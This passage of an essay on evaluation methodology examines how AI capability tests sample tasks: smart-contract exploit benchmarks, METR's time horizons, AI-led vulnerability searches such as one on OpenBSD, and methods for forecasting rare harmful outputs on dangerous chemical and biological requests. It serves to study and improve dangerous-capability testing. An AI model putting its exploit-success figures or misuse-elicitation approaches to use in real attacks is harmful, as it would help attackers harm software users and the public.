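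Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a more deliberate comparison using ordinary software in *SEC-bench*. They tested two older models on vulnerabilities from their collection of flaws in C and C++ programs, drawing 15 at random from before the models' cutoffs and 15 from after. They asked the models to trigger each flaw and to repair it.

| Task and model | Solved before cutoff | Solved after cutoff |
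|---|---|---|
| Trigger the flaw, GPT-4o | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Trigger the flaw, Claude 3 Haiku | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Repair the flaw, GPT-4o | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Repair the flaw, Claude 3 Haiku | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

Lee and colleagues found no significant difference (p = 0.27), but their sample was too small to be likely to detect one. Each gap in the table is a single task, or 6.7 percentage points. For GPT-4o's repairs, only a fall from five successes to none would have been significant. To detect a fall from 33% to 20% reliably, an evaluator needs about 170 tasks on each side of the cutoff. The 2024 GPT-4 study was also too small, with 11 vulnerabilities after the cutoff and four before.

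*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same collection of thefts as SCONE-bench but includes more cases, 541 in all. It compares 455 from before 2025 with 86 from 2025 onwards. When Claude Opus 4.7 had to name the type of flaw and the faulty function, its score fell from 36.3% on the older cases to 20.9% on the newer ones, a gap that would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. When the model received both facts and had to write the attack, its score fell only from 44.9% to 38.8%, which could easily be chance.

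This pattern fits Huang and colleagues' explanation that memory helps more with recognising a flaw than with writing new code to exploit it. But they treat all thefts from 2025 onwards as later than every model's cutoff, and that is doubtful. Anthropic's update of SCONE-bench puts the latest cutoff among its models, which include Opus 4.7, at 1 January 2026, so some of the "new" cases may have been in the training data. Some of the drop may also come from newer thefts being harder to classify. Testing a second model whose training covered both groups would help separate this effect from that of memory, since the cutoff could not explain a drop in its score.

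The largest drop in scores after a cutoff was probably not caused by memorization. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a curated set of smart-contract flaws, most of them from public code-review contests. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) suspected that models had trained on the contest reports, so they collected 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model they tested. The best agent had scored 61.1% at exploiting the curated flaws. On the new thefts, five agents made a total of 110 attempts, and all failed.

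Yet the best agent identified 65% of the flaws in the new thefts, compared with 47.5% in the curated set, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that memory should help most with identification. Models can also exploit contracts they have not read about, since Opus 4.5 exploited 65% of the SCONE-bench contracts robbed after its cutoff. One of the agents that failed on all 22 thefts used its successor, Opus 4.6. But SCONE-bench gives the agent the contract's source code and balances, a million units of currency and eight tries, while Peng and colleagues' agents had to gather the data and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. These differences probably explain more of these failures than memorisation does, and Peng and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that the models had memorised the older tasks.

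### Twelve thefts worth $35 million

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues ran an updated SCONE-bench on 12 contracts robbed after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, while the next-best model took about $20 million. The 95% interval for 12 successes in 12 is 74% to 100%, so the success rate is fairly well established for thefts of this kind. The dollar total is much less stable because most of the money comes from one contract.

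Cheng and colleagues do not list how much the model took from each contract, but the real losses give a rough idea. The Defiant's *Truebit Hack Wipes Out TRU in First Major Exploit of 2026* puts the loss at Truebit, one of the 12, at about $26.4 million. Makina, another of the 12, lost $5 million, according to MEXC's list. If the model took about as much as the real thieves did, these two contracts account for 90% of the total, and the other ten yielded less than $4 million combined.

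| Set of thefts | Total | Share from the largest |
|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, 34 thefts from 2025 | $4.6 million | 92% from two |
| SCONE-bench, 12 thefts from 2026 | $35 million | About 75% from one, 90% from two |
| CyberChainBench, 541 thefts (real losses) | $1.1 billion | 47% from one |

Thefts are generally this uneven. In CyberChainBench, attackers made $2.1 million on average, but the median was $49,000. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount an attacker made depended mainly on how much money the contract held and had almost no relation to how complex its code was. A total in dollars therefore depends largely on which contracts are in the sample.

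The total depends heavily on when the window opens. According to BlockSec's *Newsletter* (2026), the attack on Truebit happened on 8 January, a week after the window opened. If the latest training cutoff had been in mid-January, Truebit would have been excluded and the total would have been about $9 million, though Mythos Preview's success rate would still have been 100%.

Cheng and colleagues do not say when their window closed or whether they used every suitable theft in the collection. BlockSec counts about $50 million in losses from the main incidents of January alone, more than the total for all 12 contracts. The set must therefore leave out some large thefts, unless the model took far less from them than the real thieves did.

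The 90% confidence band around the rising trend in takings comes from resampling the models, so it shows how the trend might look with other models but leaves out the uncertainty about which contracts thieves happened to rob. For a rough estimate of that uncertainty, suppose Truebit was worth $26.4 million, Makina $5 million and the other ten contracts $0.36 million each. If we draw 12 contracts from these at random, with repeats allowed, the total falls between about $4 million and $80 million in 90% of draws. Truebit is missing from about a third of the draws and appears at least twice in about a quarter.

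The same two contracts affect the comparison between models. Mythos Preview exploited both, Opus 4.7 exploited only Truebit, and no other model exploited either. Cheng and colleagues attribute the $15 million gap between the two best models largely to Mythos Preview being the only one to exploit everything, but Makina's real loss was only a third of that gap. Opus 4.7 cannot have taken more than about $20 million in total, so it must have taken less from Truebit than the real thief did. The rest of the gap probably comes from Mythos Preview getting more money out of the same flaw. Similarly, in the original test, GPT-5 took $1.12 million from a contract called FPC and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. A success rate counts each as one success. The dollar figure captures the difference in skill, but FPC then makes up about 95% of Opus 4.5's total, and the model's 12 other successes add only about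 $0.2 million.

Growth rates calculated from such totals also depend heavily on a few large contracts. Xiao and colleagues reported that AI agents' takings from the recently robbed contracts grew in a year from $5,000 to $4.6 million (the combined figure for three models), doubling about every 1.3 months. Without FPC and the other large contract, the final figure would be about $370,000. If none of the original $5,000 came from those two, the doubling time calculated from the first and last figures would be 1.9 months instead of 1.2.

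## METR's time horizon: tasks built for the test

Thefts from smart contracts and entries in vulnerability databases have dates, so an outsider can rebuild the list an evaluator drew from. Other widely used estimates are not based on such a list. The best known comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR designed nearly all of the tasks itself.

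METR's graph of rising task lengths has been unusually influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a team of forecasters who called the benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says the graph also helped start a campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

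### From task length to time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They hired skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

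p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here t is the task's length in human time and p is the model's chance of success. The fit finds the h and β that best match the model's results. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If o3's was five times shorter, it would succeed on 80% of 22-minute tasks and on 20% of tasks that take a person about nine hours.

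Because the curve takes length into account, the mix of long and short tasks matters less than it does for a plain success rate. Adding fifty week-long tasks that every model fails would drag down the average but should leave h roughly where it was. Selection among tasks of the same length still biases the result. If solvable tasks are again r times as likely to enter the test, and r is the same at every length, the odds of success are r times too high and the measured horizon becomes

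h × r^(1/β).

With the β from the o3 example (about 0.86), making solvable tasks half as likely to be included lowers the estimated horizon to 45% of its true value, while making them twice as likely raises it to 224%.

### Where the tasks come from

| Task set | Contents | Human time per task | Tasks in 2025 | Tasks in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | Single steps of software work | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
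| HCAST | Varied software tasks | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research engineering | 8 hours | 7 | 5 |

The suite has no sampling frame. About nine months after the paper, METR's Thomas Kwa, one of its two lead authors, wrote that METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. He said METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but acknowledged that selection bias is still possible and that the population behind the suite is not very well defined. This is a basic problem because Nguyen and Fithian's formal definition of a time horizon requires a population of tasks.

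The original paper criticised other benchmarks for favouring tasks on which current models struggle compared with people. METR's practice of choosing tasks that models "can't do yet" does no harm if the builders are just choosing longer tasks. But if, among tasks that take people two hours, they prefer the ones that look hard for an AI, the measured horizon will be too short, especially for the models they had in mind, and later models will seem to have improved more than they did.

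Automatic grading probably biases the estimate in the opposite direction, upward. Developers can train models on anything a program can grade, so Kwa thinks it is hard to build gradable tasks that don't overestimate performance on real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that success dropped substantially in a follow-up study that graded the work as a whole. Nobody has measured which of the two biases is larger.

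People succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR left out the failed attempts when it calculated task lengths from human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. In the 2026 suite, 29% of tasks had no usable human time, so METR used a value from an expert instead.

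### Checks against more realistic work

Kwa and colleagues tested whether their results held beyond their own tidy tasks. They first applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from large open-source projects, filtered so that a program can check the solutions. Horizons again grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. The researchers suspect the difference comes from the human completion times, which SWE-bench's annotators had estimated. The annotators underestimated the times most for the easiest tasks, which makes weak models look weaker and growth look faster.

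METR also scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, has limited resources or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks. This supports the trend, but only within the range of messiness in METR's suite. Every task in the suite has an automatic grader, which real work rarely has.

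The third check used a small number of issues from METR's own code repositories. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix them. The models' success rates matched the predictions from their horizons when task length was measured in contractor time, but fell below them when it was measured in maintainer time. If the same ratio held elsewhere, o3's 110-minute horizon would correspond to only 6 to 22 minutes of a maintainer's time. A horizon therefore measures task length by a capable newcomer's time, and a company that reads it as its own engineers' time will overestimate the model.

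### How far a single horizon moves

In March 2026, METR examined how much its time horizon estimates depended on choices that other careful researchers might have made differently. One choice was whether to include the 34 public tasks, about 15% of the suite, which models might have seen in training. Leaving them out changed most horizons by 5% to 10% but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%.

Almost all of that fall came from RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time, while its predecessor succeeded 0% to 50% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects that the result just shows how much a few tasks can matter. In the Firefox test, too, a few targets accounted for much of the figure.

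| Choice | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published method | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Other reasonable curves | As low as about 8 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and correct the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, better results on short tasks counterintuitively shorten the horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so when a model fails a few, the fit flattens the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR stresses that its correction for errors in the human times is very uncertain.

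The published 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the last row lies just inside it. Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she does not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and their human times are more often guesses than those of shorter tasks.

A critic who writes as shash42 had objected in 2025, on related grounds, that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that determined the horizons of that year's leading models. If a model solved 7 of 14 randomly drawn tasks, the exact 95% interval for its success rate would be 23% to 77%. Extra runs on the same tasks would narrow that interval very little. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours and never solved another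 third.

The fitted curve gives a better estimate than 14 tasks alone would, because it also uses results from shorter and longer tasks. This advantage depends on the curve having the right shape. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks, letting difficulty rise unevenly with length, and their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's. This curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

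### Is the trend sturdier than the figures?

METR's staff accept much of this criticism but reply that the trend matters more than any one model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues point out that errors are correlated between models, because an unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct. They estimate the doubling time at 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this claim. A systematic error in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but no variation he tried changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

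However, these checks all reuse METR's tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a separate set of machine-learning problems and gets much longer horizons.

| Model | METR's tasks | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 14.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 37.7 hours |

The WeirdML horizons double every 4.8 months (about 146 days), close to the 143 days that METR found for 2024 models. SWE-bench horizons double every 70 days, which is twice as fast. Growth is therefore also exponential and rapid on other tasks, but its speed is uncertain by a factor of about two. Horizon lengths vary more, by a factor of three to six in this table, and Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight.

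The defence of the trend also fails if the error grows with task length. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with noticing that most of the longer tasks have no measured human time, so a consistent mistake in the guesses would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The long-run trend is solid despite this, but claims about a recent speed-up are much less so. The time horizon doubled nearly 12 times between GPT-2's 2 seconds and o3's 110 minutes, so if the long tasks were really half as long as METR thought, the doubling time would rise by only about 9%. It doubled only 2.7 times in the ten months from o3 to Opus 4.6, so the same mistake would raise the doubling time for that period from under four months to almost six.

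### The November 2026 update

By May 2026 METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it needed harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

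Adding tasks makes it harder to compare new horizons with old ones. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. But METR reused the old figures for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them, so the early part of the trend could not have changed.

The models did worse on the tasks in the update that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. An evaluator who tested only checkable tasks would get a more alarming picture of automated AI research than one who tested only tasks requiring judgement.

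Some of METR's conclusions rest on very few tasks. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) calls the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview. That evidence can be enough to show an advance, but not to estimate a success rate.

Fast growth makes errors in the level of the horizon matter less for forecasts. If horizons double every four months, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the predicted date for crossing a threshold by only four months. But fast growth doesn't make the error matter less to someone who has to decide whether a particular model has crossed the threshold today.

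### Could a date window supply the tasks?

Evidence from real work suggests that METR's horizons are too long for many purposes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on another index. If the companies counted their own engineers' time, the gap between contractors and maintainers could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Messier tasks and other differences would then account for the remaining factor of about two to eight.

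An evaluator could sample such work directly. Code repositories date every pull request (a proposed change to the code), so the test could use all those that maintainers accepted in a given month, or a random sample of them. Freelance marketplaces and companies' ticket systems keep dates too. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark already contains about 1,400 freelance software jobs worth over $1 million in total. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

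Measuring human times would be the main expense. At the success rate of METR's contractors, getting three successful times for a task takes about six attempts. For 100 four-hour tasks, that is 2,400 hours, nearly as much as the whole original study. Staff tickets may come with logged hours, but those show how long insiders took. Prices are no substitute either. Kwa notes that the price of a SWE-Lancer job did not correlate with models' success, and he does not know why. If price reflects length, success on those jobs hardly depends on length, and a time horizon would mean little. The evaluator could still report the plain success rate for the window, which is often what a decision maker needs.

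Keeping only the pull requests that a program can grade would bring back much of the bias towards tidy tasks, so people would have to grade at least a random sample of the rest. The population of tasks also changes as companies adopt AI. Where models already handle the routine tickets, people mostly complete the ones the models failed, and a test built from those would make the models look worse than they are. Outsiders can rebuild a task list from a public repository, but not from a company's private tickets.

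### When there is no stream to sample

For some dangerous capabilities, evaluators can't draw even an imperfect date-bounded sample. Nobody publishes a dated list of attempts to make biological weapons, and a list detailed enough to supply test tasks would be dangerous. Evaluators have to write the tasks themselves, so any success rate depends on which tasks they chose to write.

Evaluators can still make the choice of tasks less arbitrary. Before writing any tasks, they can outline the stages of work and kinds of skill the test should cover, and have outside experts look for gaps. They can then write more tasks than they need for each combination of stage and skill, and choose among them at random. The resulting rate is a fair estimate for the pool of written tasks. Extending that estimate to the real activity still depends on expert judgement, but the experts have a written description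 to argue about. If the evaluators also commit to the tasks before the first run, they cannot drop the ones with awkward results.

A risk estimate needs a separate success rate for each stage. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of tasks in each of four stages and 10% in a fifth. Its average is 74%, but if a project must pass all five stages and successes are independent, the model completes about 7% of projects. Adding tasks for the easy stages would raise the average without changing the danger.

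Two teams could also write tasks separately from the same description. If a model solves 60% of one team's tasks and 30% of the other's, and each set is large, the gap shows roughly how much the score depends on who wrote the tasks. A report that gave only the pooled 45% would leave this out. Using two teams would double the work of writing tasks, but no statistical formula can recover the same information from one team's tasks. Similar scores would be weaker evidence, because both teams might have overlooked the same things.

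Harmless work in the same field can serve as an outside check on hand-written tasks, much as SWE-bench did for METR. Biologists regularly publish new laboratory methods, and an evaluator could sample harmless ones published within a chosen date window to test whether a model can plan experiments or find mistakes in them. If the model does far better on the hand-written tasks than on this sample, the hand-written tasks may be too easy. The comparison reveals little about steps that have no harmless counterpart.

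Readers cannot inspect the tasks, since they have to stay secret. But evaluators can show a few cleared reviewers the whole pool, including discarded tasks, and publish how many tasks they wrote, discarded and used.

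## When one rare success matters more than the average

Random draws, date windows and pools of hand-written tasks all help an evaluator estimate a success rate for a wider set of tasks. Someone worried about catastrophe may object that this is the wrong number to estimate.

Attackers choose their targets, so a model's failures on difficult software don't protect easier software. Attackers can also try many times, because a failed attempt may cost only a few dollars and goes unnoticed when they are searching their own copy of a program. One success can be enough, because a single flaw in a popular operating system exposes every computer that runs it. The danger therefore depends on the best result an attacker can get, and an average over ordinary tasks understates it.

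The premise about targets is well supported. In Anthropic's Firefox test, the model could choose among many crashes, and nearly all its successes came from two bugs. Whether one success is enough depends on the target. AI agents searched 2,849 new smart contracts and found two flaws, which together were worth less than $4,000, barely more than the search cost.

Even a very unlikely success becomes likely over enough independent attempts. If each run has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent runs have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and 3,000 runs have a 95% chance.

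Real runs are often not independent. Suppose one program in ten contains a flaw that the model finds in 1% of runs, and the other nine contain nothing it can find. The average success rate is still 0.1% per run, but 1,000 runs on one randomly chosen program have only about a 10% chance of finding a flaw. An attacker who spreads the 1,000 runs over 1,000 programs has a 63% chance, the same as if the runs were independent. Repeated attempts are therefore more valuable to an attacker who can choose targets.

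Repetition also helps when a model is already strong. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, a 2026 benchmark of reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), GPT-6 Astra made four attempts at each of 262 tasks. It solved 191 tasks every time, 69 some of the time and two never. It failed 12% of single attempts, but all four attempts failed on under 1% of tasks. An attacker still has to recognise which of the four answers is right. That is easy if the right answer crashes a server, and much harder if each answer is a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to try.

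These are arguments against reporting only an average, and most of them are not arguments against random sampling. An evaluator can draw at random from the targets that attackers prefer, and can report how often at least one of ten attempts succeeds. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) suggests this measure for cases where one success is enough. But a small random sample is a poor way to find the single worst case. If one flaw among 10,000 matters more than all the others, a random sample of 40 has a 0.4% chance of including it.

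### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, shows how an average can hide a rare success. Carlini and colleagues first had Claude Mythos Preview rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. They then gave copies of the model the source code and asked each to find a vulnerability, starting from a different file and working down from the highest-rated ones. Another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

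About 1,000 runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious, found in a run that cost under $50, was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over a network.

Quoting only the $50 would be cherry-picking, because it selects one run out of 1,000 after the results are known. A budget of $50 could have paid for two or three average runs, with a roughly 0.3% chance of finding this flaw. Carlini and colleagues themselves write that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight".

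Quoting only the average is misleading too. One critical flaw in 1,000 runs is a rate of only 0.1%, but that flaw had survived 27 years of review, and the $20,000 spent on the runs is a small sum for a criminal group or a government. The average also understates the importance of the ten programs the model took over in its single pass through 7,000 OSS-Fuzz entry points. A fair summary gives the worst finding, the number of runs and the total cost.

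Even the $20,000 figure reflects some hindsight, since OpenBSD was one of several projects that Anthropic searched. Several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg cost about $10,000, and the flaw that Carlini and colleagues chose to describe from that search was not critical. They don't report how many projects yielded nothing serious, which an attacker would need to know before spending $20,000 on another project. A single success is also weak evidence about the success rate per run. If the runs are independent, one success in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate between 0.003% and 0.56%, so a second search of the same size could have anything from a 3% to a 99% chance of success.

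### Finding a flaw when you know where it is

After the announcement, several groups tested whether other models could find the same flaw. They gave the models very different amounts of help.

| Test | Where the model had to look | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The whole of OpenBSD | Found in one of about 1,000 runs |
| Semgrep | The file containing the flaw | No completely correct finding from five models with eight attempts each |
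| Niels Provos | The known faulty code | Identified by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then confirmed by Opus 4.6 with human steering |
| AISLE | The relevant lines, isolated in advance | Core of the flaw recovered by a small open model |

AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* shows that small models can understand the flaw, and presents this as evidence that Anthropic's model is less exceptional than it seemed. But someone who already knew the answer chose the lines of code the models were shown, which removed the search that took Anthropic 1,000 runs. Testing only faulty code also leaves out false alarms, which could make a real search with a small model expensive. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, where the models had to search a whole file, Qwen 3.6-plus came closest. It pointed to the right function in all eight attempts but presented it as the main problem only once.

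Provos had added the faulty code to OpenBSD himself in 1998. He explains in APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) that his system later used models other than Mythos Preview to find previously unreported flaws in widely used open-source software. That is much better evidence of an ability to search for flaws, because nobody knew about these ones beforehand.

### A model of the greatest danger

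An evaluator who cares most about the worst case can try to estimate it directly. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* gives a mathematical model for this. It places every test on a single scale of danger, and the estimate is the level of the most dangerous test that the AI system passes. The model assumes that tests never produce false positives, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

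How far too low depends on the tests' sensitivity, k, which is the rate at which they detect a capability per unit of the scale. If the system's true level is Y and k is constant, the chance that the estimate is no higher than some lower level y is

e^(−k(Y − y)).

Once Y is well above zero, the estimate is too low by about 1/k on average. That is half a point when k = 2 and two points when k = 0.5.

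The same formula gives the chance of missing a threshold. If the threshold is at 5 and the system has reached 10, tests with k = 0.5 throughout miss the crossing 8% of the time. If k drops to 0.1 above level 6 because the evaluators have few hard tests, the miss rate rises to 41%. A set of tests that works well for today's systems can therefore fail for the next ones.

The formula also shows a weakness in the worst-case objection. The greatest danger found depends on k, and therefore on which tests the evaluators ran and how many. Adding tests can raise this estimate but never lower it, so a team that runs more tests will tend to report a more dangerous system. The estimate also doesn't account for frequency, so one success in 1,000 counts the same as 900 in 1,000.

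That paper does not fit the model to real data. It discusses evaluations by Apollo Research and METR but derives no value of k from either. A single scale is also hard to defend, because it would have to rank a flaw that crashes millions of machines against one that gives full control of a few.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

An evaluator may test a chatbot on 1,000 queries before the public sends it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper led by Anthropic, describes an attempt to predict the worst of the later queries from the small test. The method uses the fact that a model that refuses a request nearly every time still has a small probability of complying.

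They first measure this probability, p, for every test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small values. They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The points tend to fall near a straight line. Extending the line to a share of one in a million gives a forecast for the riskiest of a million queries.

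The researchers tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the single riskiest query were that close, and 34% were too low. Accuracy within a factor of ten is good enough for an early warning but too coarse for deciding whether a model has crossed a 10% threshold, since with a forecast of 3% the true value could be anywhere from 0.3% to 30%.

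The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt to the model. It therefore doesn't account for attackers choosing their targets, which is the first premise of the worst-case objection. The researchers checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test.

Later work has improved one part of the method and cast doubt on another. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because measuring harmful answers in general took too many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number needed by a factor of 10 to 20. They sampled from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. With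 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answers.

They also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so choosing test queries also means choosing their wording. Their forecasts for unseen queries were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because they had split a pool of rewordings at random. Most of the unseen queries were probably new versions of requests already in the test set.

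In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the 2025 method on a harder case, real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. The cause they identify also applies to far more serious failures. If a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test, the forecast reflects only the other kinds. For example, if one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100.

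Other estimators have their own biases. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several on small models and found that some returned zero for events that do happen, while another tended to overestimate. The best choice depended on which error was worse. Safety auditors might reasonably prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate.

### What a failed search can rule out

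A worst case is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how hard they looked for it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can rule out misuse only if the evaluators are better than attackers at getting results from the model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of more effort by letting models use 10 to 1,000 times as much text as standard tests allow and submit repeated answers. Scores on several benchmarks, including cybersecurity tasks, kept rising well past the usual limits, and newer models generally scored higher at the larger limits.

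McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a curve over the amount of computation used. The high-computation end shows what a well-funded attacker might achieve, and the low-computation end shows what almost anyone could. For a search like the one of OpenBSD, evaluators should also report how they chose the targets and include the searches that found nothing.

A complete lack of success still leaves room for substantial risk. If a model fails all of n randomly drawn tasks, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is the p that solves

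(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

With no successes in 40 tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 7.2%. The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of tasks, gives 7.5%. At a true rate of 7%, an attacker who tried 100 independent tasks would almost certainly succeed at least once. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 tasks without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Forty failed attempts at one task do not give such a bound for other tasks. In Semgrep's test, each model's eight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 31% per attempt on that one file.

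### Testing severe cases more often

A representative sample of conversations can help predict whether misbehaviour will become more or less frequent, but it can easily miss a rare failure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared representative samples with deliberately difficult ones at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a uniform sample of past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed by at least half, this predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. But a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting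 for the oversampling.

The same approach works for hacking tasks. Suppose a register lists 10,000 flaws, of which 500 are severe. A simple random sample of 200 would include only about ten severe ones. The evaluator instead draws 100 severe flaws and 100 others.

| | Ordinary flaws | Severe flaws |
|---|---|---|
| On the register | 9,500 | 500 |
| Tested | 100 | 100 |
| Exploited | 30 | 4 |
| Estimated number exploitable on the register | 2,850 | 20 |

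The raw success rate, 34 out of 200 or 17%, does not describe any real population. Weighting each group by its share of the register gives 2,870 out of 10,000, or 28.7%. For severe flaws, the success rate in the same test is 4%, with a 95% interval of 1% to 10%, so the model could probably exploit between 5 and 50 of the severe flaws on the register. An attacker may need only one. If the sample had included only ten severe flaws, the evaluator would have had about a two in three chance of seeing no successes among them.

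The overall rate is less precise because the evaluator tested fewer ordinary flaws. Its margin of error grows from about 6 points to 8.5. The evaluator also has to define "severe" before testing, using public information such as severity scores. Moving a flaw into the severe group because the model exploited it would reintroduce cherry-picking.

Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures through oversampling may be dangerous even during a test, so the evaluator needs stronger containment than for ordinary tasks. Oversampling also can't reveal a kind of failure that is missing from the sampling frame. Williams and colleagues expect this problem when a new model gains abilities that were never used in past conversations, because no weighting of those conversations would reveal the new failures.

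## A sampling procedure for evaluators, worked through

Suppose a regulator hires an evaluator to measure how often a new AI model can exploit recently published flaws in open-source web applications. The example and its numbers are invented, but it involves the same decisions that changed the rates in CVE-Bench, CVE-Genie and the tests of Claude Mythos Preview. If the evaluator makes those decisions before the first run, there are far fewer ways to skew the sample towards a particular result.

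### A plan that predates the tasks

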